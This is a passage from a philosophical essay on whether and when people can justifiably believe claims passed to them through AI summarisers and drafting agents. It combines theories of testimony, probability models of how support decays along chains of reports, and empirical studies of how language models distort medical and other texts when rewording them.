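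Many philosophers think that hearers may believe a speaker by default. But Ernest Sosa, whose view Freiman describes, holds that we need a rational basis for accepting what an instrument indicates, and that we build one by using it. On that view, the pharmacist would need some experience of the system's drafts before believing one. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. DuVall argues that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main accounts of testimony justifies believing something merely because a language model produced it.

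Freiman objects that theories of instruments do not suit machines that produce sentences. A fuel gauge shows half full because of the fuel in the tank, and applying such a theory means checking whether the gauge and the driver's eyes are reliable. Freiman wants a theory that can also be used to assess the content of what a chatbot produces.

Sentences alone can't make the difference, though, since a thermometer that announces "It is 20 degrees" through a loudspeaker is still a thermometer. The range of possible outputs matters more. The thermometer's announcements depend on a single quantity, so a few comparisons with a good thermometer show how far to rely on it. A summariser can produce a sentence about anything in an article, and it might consistently report effect sizes correctly but regularly omit age limits. An overall accuracy figure would hide this. If the draft is an instrument reading,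 the pharmacist needs to know how reliable the summariser is for this kind of sentence.

### A category of its own

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes AI-testimony as a separate concept. Theories of testimony usually assume that a testifier intends to testify, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent, and can be trusted, not merely relied on. Freiman accepts that machines meet none of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker, for instance, calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", although she thinks passengers can reasonably believe them.

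On Freiman's definition, a person obtains knowledge of a claim by AI-testimony if:

- a conversational AI produces an output that states the claim, or from which the person can infer it;
- an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences the output much as they would experience a human's testimony;
- the claim is true.

A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not qualify as AI-testimony, because no AI generated it. Neither does a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for AI-testimony, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

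As an account of knowledge, this is too generous, because a chatbot's lucky guess could meet all four conditions. Freiman probably means only to identify a source of knowledge, and to let other theories decide when that source is good enough. But then the pharmacist can't tell from the concept whether to believe the draft. Bell (2026) similarly objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that the new label leaves the hard questions about justification unanswered.

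Bell also argues that the definition leaves out cases it should include. For example, a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. The professor can tell that a language model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony because a human selected it. The drug example has the same problem, since only the draft on the pharmacist's screen clearly qualifies. The summary does not, because the drafting agent that receives it is not a person, and presumably neither does the guidance that the physician reads after the pharmacist has edited it.

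### Treating the system as if it were a speaker

Bell instead proposes keeping the ordinary concept of testimony and treating AI systems as if they were testifiers, as long as the comparison holds. To judge when it holds, Bell adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. The AI system must share the features that explain the property of interest in the human case, and no known difference may undermine the comparison.

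If the clinic has to choose between two summarisers, it can look at track records and signs of bias, as people do when choosing between human experts, because these help show which is more likely to be right. But one of Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert is that the layperson has not done the expert's reasoning, and Bell points out that applying this condition literally to AI would excuse users from tasks they could easily do themselves. For example, a pharmacist could decline to look up the trial's age limit on the grounds that nobody at the clinic had done so.

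Bell lists several ways people differ from AI systems, including sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong. The assurance view depends on features like these, so treating the system as if it were a speaker can't show that the pharmacist may take its word.

A summariser might be more like a person who reports what someone else said. Ted Mark proposed an account of this kind at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). He argued that a user is justified in believing a claim from a language model if an authority on the subject asserts it somewhere, the model reliably reports the assertion, and the user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter. On this account, a summary that drops the age limit fails because the trial researchers never asserted that the drug works for all adults. But the account doesn't fit Baggio's imaginary diagnostic system,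 because nobody had asserted what was wrong with Tom. Greco suggested at the same conference that different accounts may suit different technologies, which seems sensible given how different these two systems are.

### Do chatbots speak?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that chatbots are speakers in the full sense. They start from what they take to be simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and tells the user that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions and makes assertions. They treat these connections between mental features as reasonable steps that strong evidence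 could block in a particular case.

The most obvious objection to the starting point is that "understands" is used loosely here, as "says" is when we say that a calculator "says" that 87 times 9 is 783. *Going Whole Hog* argues against this kind of view for a whole chapter. Its predecessor, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), acknowledged that it had not refuted it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs. They argue that nothing in how a model picks its next word separates true continuations from false ones. Cappelen and Dever reply to arguments from mechanism in general that a system that predicts words might also do more than that. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. The reply is fair, but it only removes an argument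 against machine beliefs. The case in favour still rests on the observation that ChatGPT understands questions, which sceptics dispute.

Some papers take intermediate positions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find support for both sides and conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions". Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, holds that language models take part in linguistic practice but are not responsible speakers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) separates what the words mean from whether the chatbot means them. This distinction helps in the drug example, because the pharmacist can understand and check a sentence in the draft without deciding whether the AI meant it.

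Graham took up Cappelen and Dever's argument in a talk at the Irvine conference, "Did Claude Tell You That?", but the abstract doesn't include a verdict. In his earlier paper, he argues that "testimony" has several senses, and that the epistemology of testimony covers all beliefs based on comprehension, whether or not they are based on testimony. On that view, if reading a chatbot's output is a form of comprehension, we can ask when the resulting belief is justified without first settling whether the chatbot told us anything.

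Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that a chatbot has beliefs and intentions and says things, it may still be unable to give assurances, because an assurance also requires someone who can answer for it. A small child has beliefs and intentions and says things, but nobody would accept the child's word that a drug is safe. Cappelen and Dever leave the ethical implications of their view for later work.

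### What happens in the middle of the chain

On the assurance view, the patient can rely on the physician's word, and the physician on the pharmacist's. The trial authors also gave their word to their readers. The summariser and the drafting agent gave no such assurance, so the pharmacist has to treat the draft as evidence, like the photograph in Grice's example. This need not break the chain, because evidence can also justify a belief. But a pharmacist who knows nothing about how well such drafts match their articles has neither an assurance nor good evidence, so nothing justifies what the pharmacist tells the physician.

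If justification depends only on reliability, it matters little whether we classify such drafts as testimony, AI-testimony or instrument readings. If nine in ten are accurate, the classification doesn't change that.

Goldberg's version of reliabilism may be an exception. According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, the processes it adds to the hearer's own are cognitive. If the summariser is only an instrument, it may have no cognitive processes, and one could then treat its mistakes as bad luck in the patient's surroundings. On that view, a pharmacist who made the same mistakes at the same rate would undermine the patient's justification, while the software would not. It is hard to see why the patient's belief should be better founded when the mistakes come from software. A reliabilist would do better to count every process that affects what the patient hears.

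### Signing without checking

Sparrow and Flenady think we usually overlook the testimony gap because someone, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has already vouched for the machine. Once a suitable person has vouched for it, others may be justified in relying on its output. At the clinic, that person is presumably the pharmacist.

But a pharmacist might sign the drafts without reading them. If the drug then harmed someone, the pharmacist would have to answer for it, and Sparrow and Flenady say that "the machine said so" would be an excuse, not a justification. Yet if the draft had left out the trial's age limit, the physician would receive the same text as if the clinic had no pharmacist, so the signature would not have made the error any less likely.

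Sparrow and Flenady write that, in most circumstances, the person vouching must have some way of assessing whether the machine is working properly. That person need not understand its inner workings, and it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. So a pharmacist who had compared several hundred earlier drafts with their articles might reasonably vouch for a new one without opening the article. But in that case the comparisons provide the support, and they would provide just as much if the pharmacist gave the physician the results and accepted no responsibility for the draft.

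Responsibility can still help indirectly, because people who expect to be blamed for errors have a reason to look for them. Where pharmacists normally read what they sign, a signature is therefore evidence that someone has read the draft. On an evidentialist view, a physician may rely on the signature if they have no reason to suspect that the draft went unread. The signature is much weaker evidence for a physician who knows that the pharmacist has forty drafts to sign before lunch.

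Asking a pharmacist to sign forty drafts before lunch would also be unfair to them. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people may become responsible for claims they could not vouch for. A clinic that requires a signature but leaves no time to open the article puts its pharmacists in that position. If a patient then asks how anyone knows the drug works, the physician can cite the guidance and the pharmacist can cite the draft, but neither can say what the trial found.

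## How much support is lost at each step?

If neither the physician nor the pharmacist can say what the trial found, the patient depends on how accurately each link passed the result on. Even if each of the five links gets it right 19 times out of 20, the small losses compound from step to step. People have been trying since the seventeenth century to calculate how quickly this happens.

### Hooper's reporters and Laplace's witnesses

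In 1699, the English clergyman George Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, expressed the credibility of a report as a sum of money. Suppose someone tells you that you have come into £1,200, and you would give up at most one-sixth of that sum to insure against the news being false. The report is then worth £1,000 to you, or five-sixths of certainty. If your informant only heard the news from another, equally credible person, the report is worth five-sixths of £1,000, or about £833. With a third equally credible reporter, it is worth about £694.

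Hooper noticed that this is the same arithmetic as discounting a future payment. If each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty they received, equivalent to discounting at 6% interest, half the certainty is gone after twelve reporters. If each passes on 100/101, it takes 70 reporters. He thought that a spoken tradition might retain only 100/106 of its certainty after each twenty years, and so fall to half in 240 years. Each written copy might last a century and retain 100/101, so the certainty would take 7,000 years to fall to half.

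Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the same rule in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his example, twenty witnesses pass a story from one to the next, and each testimony has a probability of 9/10. Multiplying these gives about 0.122, so Laplace put the probability of the event at less than 1/8. He compared the loss to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass, and complained that historians had paid too little attention to it. By the same rule, five links that are each right 95% of the time give a product of 0.774.

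### What the product measures

The product is the probability that no link made a mistake. The probability that the claim is true can be higher, because a claim can still be true after a mistake. One link may undo another's error, or may misread its source and write something that happens to be true. Hooper overlooked this and concluded that once the certainty had fallen to half, it was "an equal Lay, whether the Report be true or no".

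The product also ignores how probable the claim was before anyone reported it. Later in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace shows why this matters with a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten. Someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and the witness announces that it was 79. The probability that it was 79 is 9/10. A lying witness could have named any of the 999 numbers left in the urn, so would rarely have named 79.

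Now suppose the urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the white ball came out. The ball is nearly always black, and a witness who lies about a black ball can only say that it was white. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1008, or less than 1%, even though the witness is as reliable as before.

A report that a drug works may be more like the report of a white ball than the report of number 79. If most of the drugs researchers test for some purpose don't work, there are many opportunities for a false report of success, and the false report is always that the drug works.

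### A model with two answers

To allow for mistakes that cancel out, suppose the only possible answers are that the drug lowers the risk of stroke and that it doesn't. With probability p, each link passes on the answer it receives; otherwise, it passes on the opposite answer. The trial authors count as the first link. The answer they receive is the truth about the drug, which their trial may get wrong.

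Let c be the probability that one link's report is right. The next report can be right in two ways. Either the next link faithfully passes on a right answer, which has probability pc, or it reverses a wrong one, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − c). So:

next c = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides and rearranging gives:

next c − 1/2 = (2p − 1)(c − 1/2)

A coin toss would be right half the time, so c − 1/2 is the report's lead over a coin toss, and every link multiplies that lead by 2p − 1. The truth itself has a lead of 1/2. After n links, the last report is therefore right with probability:

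1/2 + 1/2(2p − 1)ⁿ

For p = 0.95 and five links, the probability that the final answer is correct is 0.795, about two percentage points more than the product, 0.774. Nearly all of the difference comes from cases in which exactly two links reverse the answer.

Laplace had already worked out the formula above in the 1820 edition of his main treatise on probability, *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, using a line of witnesses who pass on the number of a ticket drawn from an urn. The formula applies when the urn holds two tickets. With infinitely many, it becomes the simple product, because a later mistake practically never restores the right number. After twenty witnesses who are each right nine times in ten, the last report is right with probability 0.506 if there are two tickets, 0.185 if there are ten, and 0.122 if there are infinitely many. The figure in his popular essay is thus correct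 only for a story with very many possible versions. In each case, as the chain gets longer, the probability that the last report is right approaches the probability the ticket had before anyone spoke.

If the links differ in reliability, each contributes a factor of 2p − 1, and the factors multiply. A link that is right half the time contributes a factor of zero, so the final report is right only half the time, however reliable the other links are. The second clinic described earlier has a link like this, because its summariser gets about half its summaries wrong. Even a moderately poor link makes a large difference. With four links at 0.99 and one at 0.7, the final report is right only 68% of the time. A link that is nearly always wrong contributes a negative factor, and two negative factors make a positive one. This is how Lackey's Bertha, who mistakes deer for horses and then lies about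 it, can be a good source on deer.

By the same formula, each link has to be right about 99% of the time for the last of five reports to be right 95% of the time. The error rate at every link would have to fall from one in twenty to about one in a hundred.

### From the report to the patient's belief

The patient wants to know how probable it is that the drug works, given that the physician says it does. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the physician's statement is as evidence. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the drug works, divided by the probability of hearing it if the drug doesn't. With a single link at 0.95, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. After five such links, it is 0.795/0.205, or about 3.9.

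Multiplying the ratio by the odds on the claim before the report gives the odds after it. If one in ten drugs of this kind works, the odds start at 1 to 9. Hearing the result from a single reliable link raises them to 19 to 9, a probability of 0.68, while hearing it through five links raises them only to 3.9 to 9, a probability of 0.30.

| Links, each with p = 0.95 | No link makes a mistake | Last report is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works, starting from 0.10 |
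|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9.5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.12 |

Most of the support is lost early in the chain. The second link alone halves the likelihood ratio, while going from ten links to twenty changes little because little support remains by the tenth.

The numbers also raise a problem for reliabilism. If the patient believes every report that comes through the chain, positive or negative, about 80% of the resulting beliefs will be true, which looks like a reliable process. But only 30% of the patient's beliefs that some drug *works* will be true. Whether the patient is justified then depends on which description of the process the reliabilist picks, which is the generality problem again. The case is easier for an evidentialist, at least if the patient knows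 the figures. The physician's statement has tripled the probability that the drug works, but the patient should still think that it probably doesn't.

### Fading foundations

So far, errors in both directions have been equally likely. A more general model comes from an old dispute about whether a chain of reasons could go on forever. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) trace the dispute and try to settle it in *Fading Foundations*. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell argued that if each claim in an endless series is only probable given the next, the probability of the first claim must be zero, because it is the product of infinitely many fractions. They left out the possibility that a claim is true even when the reason for it is false, which adds to the claim's probability. Hans Reichenbach pointed this out to Russell in a letter of March 1949, and Russell admitted the mistake about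 three weeks later. Lewis still doubted in 1952 that the correction would make any difference.

With the missing term put back, the calculation goes as follows. Call the claim at the end A1, the claim that supports it A2, and so on back towards the origin. Let a be the probability that A1 is true if A2 is true, and b the probability that A1 is true if A2 is false. Then:

P(A1) = aP(A2) + b(1 − P(A2)) = b + (a − b)P(A2)

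If a and b are the same at every step, P(A2) depends on P(A3) in the same way. Substituting gives:

P(A1) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²P(A3)

Each further substitution adds another term in b and multiplies the contribution of the far end of the chain by a − b. If a − b is less than one, that contribution shrinks towards zero, while the sum of the other terms approaches b/(1 − a + b). Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations".

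Their main example is a bacterium called Barbara, who may have inherited a certain trait. A bacterium has the trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not, so the probability approaches 0.8 over many generations. With ten generations between Barbara and a founding ancestor, the ancestor still matters a good deal. Barbara's probability of having the trait is 0.914 if the ancestor had it and 0.345 if not. With a hundred generations between them, the probabilities are 0.801 and 0.796.

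The earlier formulas are special cases of this one. If b is zero, a claim can be true only if the one before it was, so the probabilities multiply and the limit is zero. If a is p and b is 1 − p, the formula reduces to the two-answer model, and the limit is one half.

In the drug example, let A1 be the claim that the physician's statement is right, A2 the claim that the clinic's guidance is right, and so on back to A6, the claim that the trial data point to the right answer. Take a = 0.95 and b = 0.2. This value of b means that a link working from a wrong text still gets the answer right one time in five, perhaps because the pharmacist knows better or because the model's training included better information. The limit is again 0.8. After five steps, the physician's statement is right with probability 0.85 if the data were good and 0.61 if they were misleading. After twenty steps, the probabilities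 are 0.801 and 0.797.

A claim can therefore stay probable at the end of a chain while hardly depending on its source. A patient twenty steps away would hear the truth four times out of five, but it would make almost no difference whether the trial had been any good, because the information would come from general medical knowledge that the links had added. This may be harmless when the trial confirms what most experts already thought. But if the trial overturned that view, links that "correct" a text towards it would remove what was new, and the figure of 0.8 would no longer apply.

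The same numbers describe a much worse chain if each A instead means that the text at that link *states* that the drug works. Then b = 0.2 means that a link whose source reported no benefit still reports one a fifth of the time. The probability that the patient hears that the drug works is 0.85 if the trial found a benefit and 0.61 if it did not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Even if the trial's finding was certain to be correct, hearing this would raise a probability of 0.10 that the drug works to only about 0.13. The patient cannot tell from the physician's sentence which kind of chain produced it.

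Foundations do not always fade. If *a* approaches one and *b* approaches zero quickly enough along the chain, the origin keeps some influence however long the chain is. Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat this as an exceptional case, because each claim then comes close to guaranteeing the next. They welcome fading, since it lets them make sense of chains with no first reason. But anyone relying on a drug trial should want the trial's influence to last. A link that copies the trial's sentence word for word has *a* close to one and *b* close to zero, which is also why Hooper thought written copies would last so much longer than spoken reports.

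### Passed along or built up?

Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that in an endless chain, justification emerges from the chain as a whole rather than from a first claim. It comes from the conditional probabilities a and b at each step. They therefore reject a bucket-brigade picture of justification. In the corresponding picture of testimony, somebody has to fill the bucket at the well, and everyone else passes it on.

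Emergence in their sense means that the calculated probability gets closer to its final value as the number of generations grows, not that it keeps rising. If Barbara's founding ancestor has the trait with probability 0.95, Barbara's own probability falls towards 0.8 as generations are added. They hold that a reason must make a claim more probable than it would be if the reason were false, but that justification also requires something more, which they leave open.

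Foundationalists, who think that justification has to start from beliefs that are not justified by other beliefs, have not been persuaded. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts the mathematics but denies that the endless chain does any justifying. Someone who knows the two inheritance rates and works out Barbara's probability from them has a good argument, but a short one, whose premises are the rates, and those may rest on ordinary observations. Someone else might believe that Barbara has the trait because her mother did, that her mother had it because her grandmother did, and so on. Each of these beliefs depends on the next for its support, and none has any support of its own. The right answer follows from the rates, but that does not help this second person, who, like the juror who went by the defendant's looks, has not based the belief on what supports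 it.

Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, argues that the result doesn't count against foundationalism and that foundationalists can accommodate such regresses. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, urge caution about what the mathematics establishes. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe it, they worry that the formal results may not explain how an infinite chain of propositions could be available to anyone as reasons.

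Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that the conditional probabilities come from observation and experiment, for instance from counting how many daughters of mutated bacteria are mutated. They do not object to a foundationalism that starts from such figures, though they stress that we can learn from them only what to expect *if* something else is the case. They therefore concede most of what the foundationalists need, and the remaining disagreement seems to be partly about wording.

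Both sides can agree that, for a chain of five links, someone has to measure a and b, which at the clinic means comparing drafts with articles and counting. If nobody has done this, neither the physician nor the patient can appeal to the reliability of the chain as a whole, though a reliabilist may say that the patient is justified by it anyway. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also think that a person may reasonably stop tracing reasons once further ones would change the probability too little to matter. With the figures used here, a physician five steps from the data has not reached that point, because the difference between 0.61 and 0.85 surely matters to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

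### Where real chains differ

The two-answer model assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. Laplace saw that this often fails. If the witness who announces number 79 has a stake in that number, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that it was drawn falls from 0.9 to 0.075. A language model has no stake, but its mistakes may still favour some answers over others. If a summariser tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, it will often write "adults" where the article had "patients over 65", but rarely the reverse. "Adults" in a summary is then weak evidence that the trial covered all adults, while "patients over 65" is stronger evidence that the article used that phrase.

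The model also assumes that whether one link makes a mistake has nothing to do with whether another does. Suppose instead that 90% of articles are so clear that no link ever misreports them, and that the other 10% are so confusing that every link is right only half the time. Each link is still right 95% of the time overall. But after five links the last report is right 95% of the time too, where the model predicts 79.5%. Clustered errors make the average better and the bad cases hopeless, since anything the patient hears about a confusing article is a coin toss. An accuracy figure for each link cannot distinguish these situations. (Shared weaknesses cause a different problem when one system checks another, because agreement between them then proves less.)

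Nobody in the model goes back to the source either. In practice, a pharmacist can open the article, and mistakes by the summariser and the drafting agent then no longer matter for any sentence the pharmacist checks against it. The value of p is also an assumption. Real error rates have to be measured in experiments, and they may change along the chain, since a claim that has already lost some of its qualifications has fewer left to lose.

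Most claims also have more than two possible versions, and more than one part. Hooper considered a story with six equally important details. If the chance that the whole story is correct is 5/6, and any error affects only one detail, the chance that a particular detail is correct is 35/36. So a summariser that gets something wrong in one article out of six might misstate the main result much less often. But this figure assumes that errors are equally likely to fall on each detail. If they fall mostly on age limits and warnings, the main result is more likely to be correct than Hooper's figure suggests, and the age limit much less likely.

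Some claims are a matter of degree, such as how much a drug lowers a risk, and each link in the chain can change the number slightly. Robin Hanson described a model of this on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and found that noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In his example, disasters are rarer the more people they kill, and someone receives a rough signal of one that would kill everyone. The news then passes through seven people, each of whom widens the spread of the estimate by 10%, so the spread almost doubles. Because enormous disasters are so rare to begin with, a sensible listener at the end puts the likely toll at about one death.

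The result depends on the noise compounding. If each person added an independent error of the same size as the first person's, seven people would increase the spread by a little under 60%. Even so, Hanson's conclusion that long chains seem unable to carry extraordinary evidence agrees with the two-answer model, in which a likelihood ratio of 3.9 is enough for an already plausible claim but far too small for a surprising one. He suggested shorter chains, or letting only the first few people adapt the message while everyone later repeats whose estimate it was and what it said. For the drug, the second option would mean copying the trial's own figure and age limit unchanged into the summary, the draft and the guidance, and rewording only the sentences around them.

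## What happens to a claim when AI systems pass it on?

Copying the trial's figure and age limit would preserve most of the trial's influence, but language models usually reword what they receive. Since 2025, several groups have measured how rewording affects a text.

The harm to justification depends on what changes. If the content changes, the patient may believe something false, or something the trial never tested. If the stated confidence changes, the claim may still be true, but the patient will believe it more firmly or less firmly than the evidence supports. If the link to the source disappears, the claim may be true and well worded, but nobody further along can check it or find out that the journal has retracted the article.

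### A telephone game with a hundred steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass texts along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps received the latest version and an instruction to pass the important parts on to the next AI agent. After 100 steps, the researchers told the model to write a version for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times in five studies, each about a different property of the text. In each study, about 200 people read either original or final versions.

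The first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, and on average 8.8 of them (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text stayed at about 50 words. The city's name survived in every run, and the sum of money usually did. But half of the hedges and reported opinions were gone after one step, and half of the quotations, percentages and durations within three. Asking for a version for human readers restored almost none of the lost details. People who read the original answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while those who read the final version answered 42%. Only 1% of the second group could name the councilman who opposed the plan.

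Retelling damaged the content, mostly through deletion, and weakened the link to the source by removing quotations and speakers' names. Ghafouri and Ferrara also infer that claims became more certain as they lost their hedges, but the article contained only two hedges, so this study is weak evidence for that. An instruction to share "the important parts" also encourages shortening. With one model and no chain of human retellers, the study can't show whether people would have done better.

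### Why moderate confidence is a loss

The second study tested stated confidence directly. It used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the connection "speculative" to one that called weight loss a "biological certainty". The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (nothing but hedges) to 10 (absolute certainty). After 100 steps, both the hedged and the confident texts had moved toward the middle. The averages for all ten lay within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5%.

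This matters because a hedge carries information about the evidence. "May lower the risk" suggests a small trial or a borderline result, while "lowers the risk" suggests a solid one. If both reach the physician as "is generally thought to lower the risk", the physician can't tell which kind of evidence there was. At the end of the experiment, the five texts that had started out firmer still scored 0.25 points higher than the other five. That is an effect size of 0.45, or a little under half the typical spread within each group. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, someone guessing from the final wording which group a text came from would be right about 59% of the time. In the two-answer model, that is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

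A physician who matches belief to wording will therefore be too sure of the weak claim and not sure enough of the strong one. The physician also can't tell this from the wording. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the confidence of the final versions as *more* appropriate than that of the originals (4.74 versus 3.72 for a hedged text, and 4.41 versus 3.65 for an assertive one).

However, all ten texts described the same facts, so the evidence can hardly have justified such different levels of confidence. The model may have been moving each text towards what its training data suggest about sweeteners, which would improve a text that dismisses doubt as "pure delusion". Such correction is harder for a claim about a new drug trial, because the training data can't contain the trial's result. To tell whether the model corrects confidence or only makes it more uniform, someone would have to run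 the experiment with claims that differ in how well the evidence supports them.

### Viewpoints, arguments and feelings

The other three studies concern material that often surrounds a claim. In one, a balanced text about data privacy presented three views as positions that people hold. On average, only 0.91 of the three views remained (an effect size of 3.03), and the share of texts that still acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. Frameworks and lists of considerations replaced phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". Readers' ratings of how fairly the text presented multiple perspectives fell from 5.90 to 4.85 out of 7. If cardiologists disagree about a drug, a draft that turns their disagreement into "three factors to consider" hides a reason for doubt.

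The fourth study combined four arguments about either a zoning proposal or a controversial campus speaker into one text. Arguments that the researchers classed as strong kept 25% of their key phrases, and weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against were preserved about equally well. When each argument was passed on alone, the gap between strong and weak almost disappeared. A valid but unexciting point therefore seems most likely to be lost when it appears alongside others, such as a minor side effect mentioned in the same paragraph as a large benefit. Readers' ratings of balance for the campus text fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, an effect size of 1.78.

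The last study used social media posts about a change of job. The two most intense posts lost more than three points on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, and readers found the final versions less genuine (effect sizes of 0.87 and 0.97). After 100 steps, anxiety was still the main emotion in 96% of the anxious posts, but disgust was still the main emotion in only 4% of the posts that had expressed it. A single instruction to write for a human reader then cut the figure for anxiety to 27%, mostly by turning the anxiety into hope. One step with a different purpose can do more damage than a hundred similar ones, so the step that turns clinical guidance into a patient leaflet may deserve more suspicion than the steps before it.

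### Rewriting without shortening

Repeated translation by language models can make a text inaccurate, even though translating doesn't require leaving anything out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. On news articles, factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. In another test, each round went through both languages, and the researchers picked one of two models at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the original supported only about 6% of the claims in the text.

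One example began as a story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds of translation through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. The figure of 50,000 remained, but it now referred to compensation instead of the car's value. Such substitutions damage the content and are harder to notice than gaps.

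Text does not always keep drifting as models pass it on. When the randomness of the model's word choice was set close to zero, a chain through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some chains of rephrasing fall into short cycles while others keep drifting. But a stable text can still lack what a particular reader needs. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. The notes remained just as useful for predicting whether patients would return to hospital, but became steadily worse for assigning diagnosis codes because fine clinical details had gone missing.

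*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the best test of whether models lose content when they aren't asked to shorten it. Every edit in the experiment can be reversed. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all the models was 50%.

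About 80% of these losses came from occasional failures that each removed at least ten points at once. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no such failure in 62% of its runs. The clustered errors described earlier would produce this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content over the first two edits. If it had kept losing content at the same proportional rate, 72% would have remained after 20 edits, but 81% did, so extrapolating from the first two edits would have overstated the loss. Short tests also did not reliably rank the models, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20.

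Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. Corruption can be harder for the next person in a chain of reliance to notice. A pharmacist, for example, may notice that a dosage table has lost a row, but not that one of its figures has changed.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries extended findings about particular patients to whole categories of people, changed results from the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations. One original reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, had improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called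 dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses and the 26 weeks.

In the worst three models, between 26% and 73% of summaries overgeneralised, depending on the model and the instruction. Experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* had summarised 100 of the same medical articles, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

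This damages the claim's content, because it now covers more people or more time, and also its stated confidence. Not every case is harmful, since Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claim, and a result can often reasonably be put in the present tense. The human group was also unusually good, because it consisted of experts writing for other experts. Other human links do worse. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites 2014 work by Sumner and colleagues on news about correlational health research. When the university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. In the notation of the last section, *a* is 0.81 and *b* is 0.18, so journalists mostly passed on an exaggeration that someone earlier had introduced.

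Kaliutau's own experiment tested how well AI systems check rewrites. He changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly", and used four models to check whether the meaning was the same. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, the checkers wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often. In one case, a checker detected that "often" had become "always" but rated the change minor and approved it. Such changes distort a claim's stated confidence and precision, and they are easiest to miss in the kind of full rewrite that a drafting agent produces.

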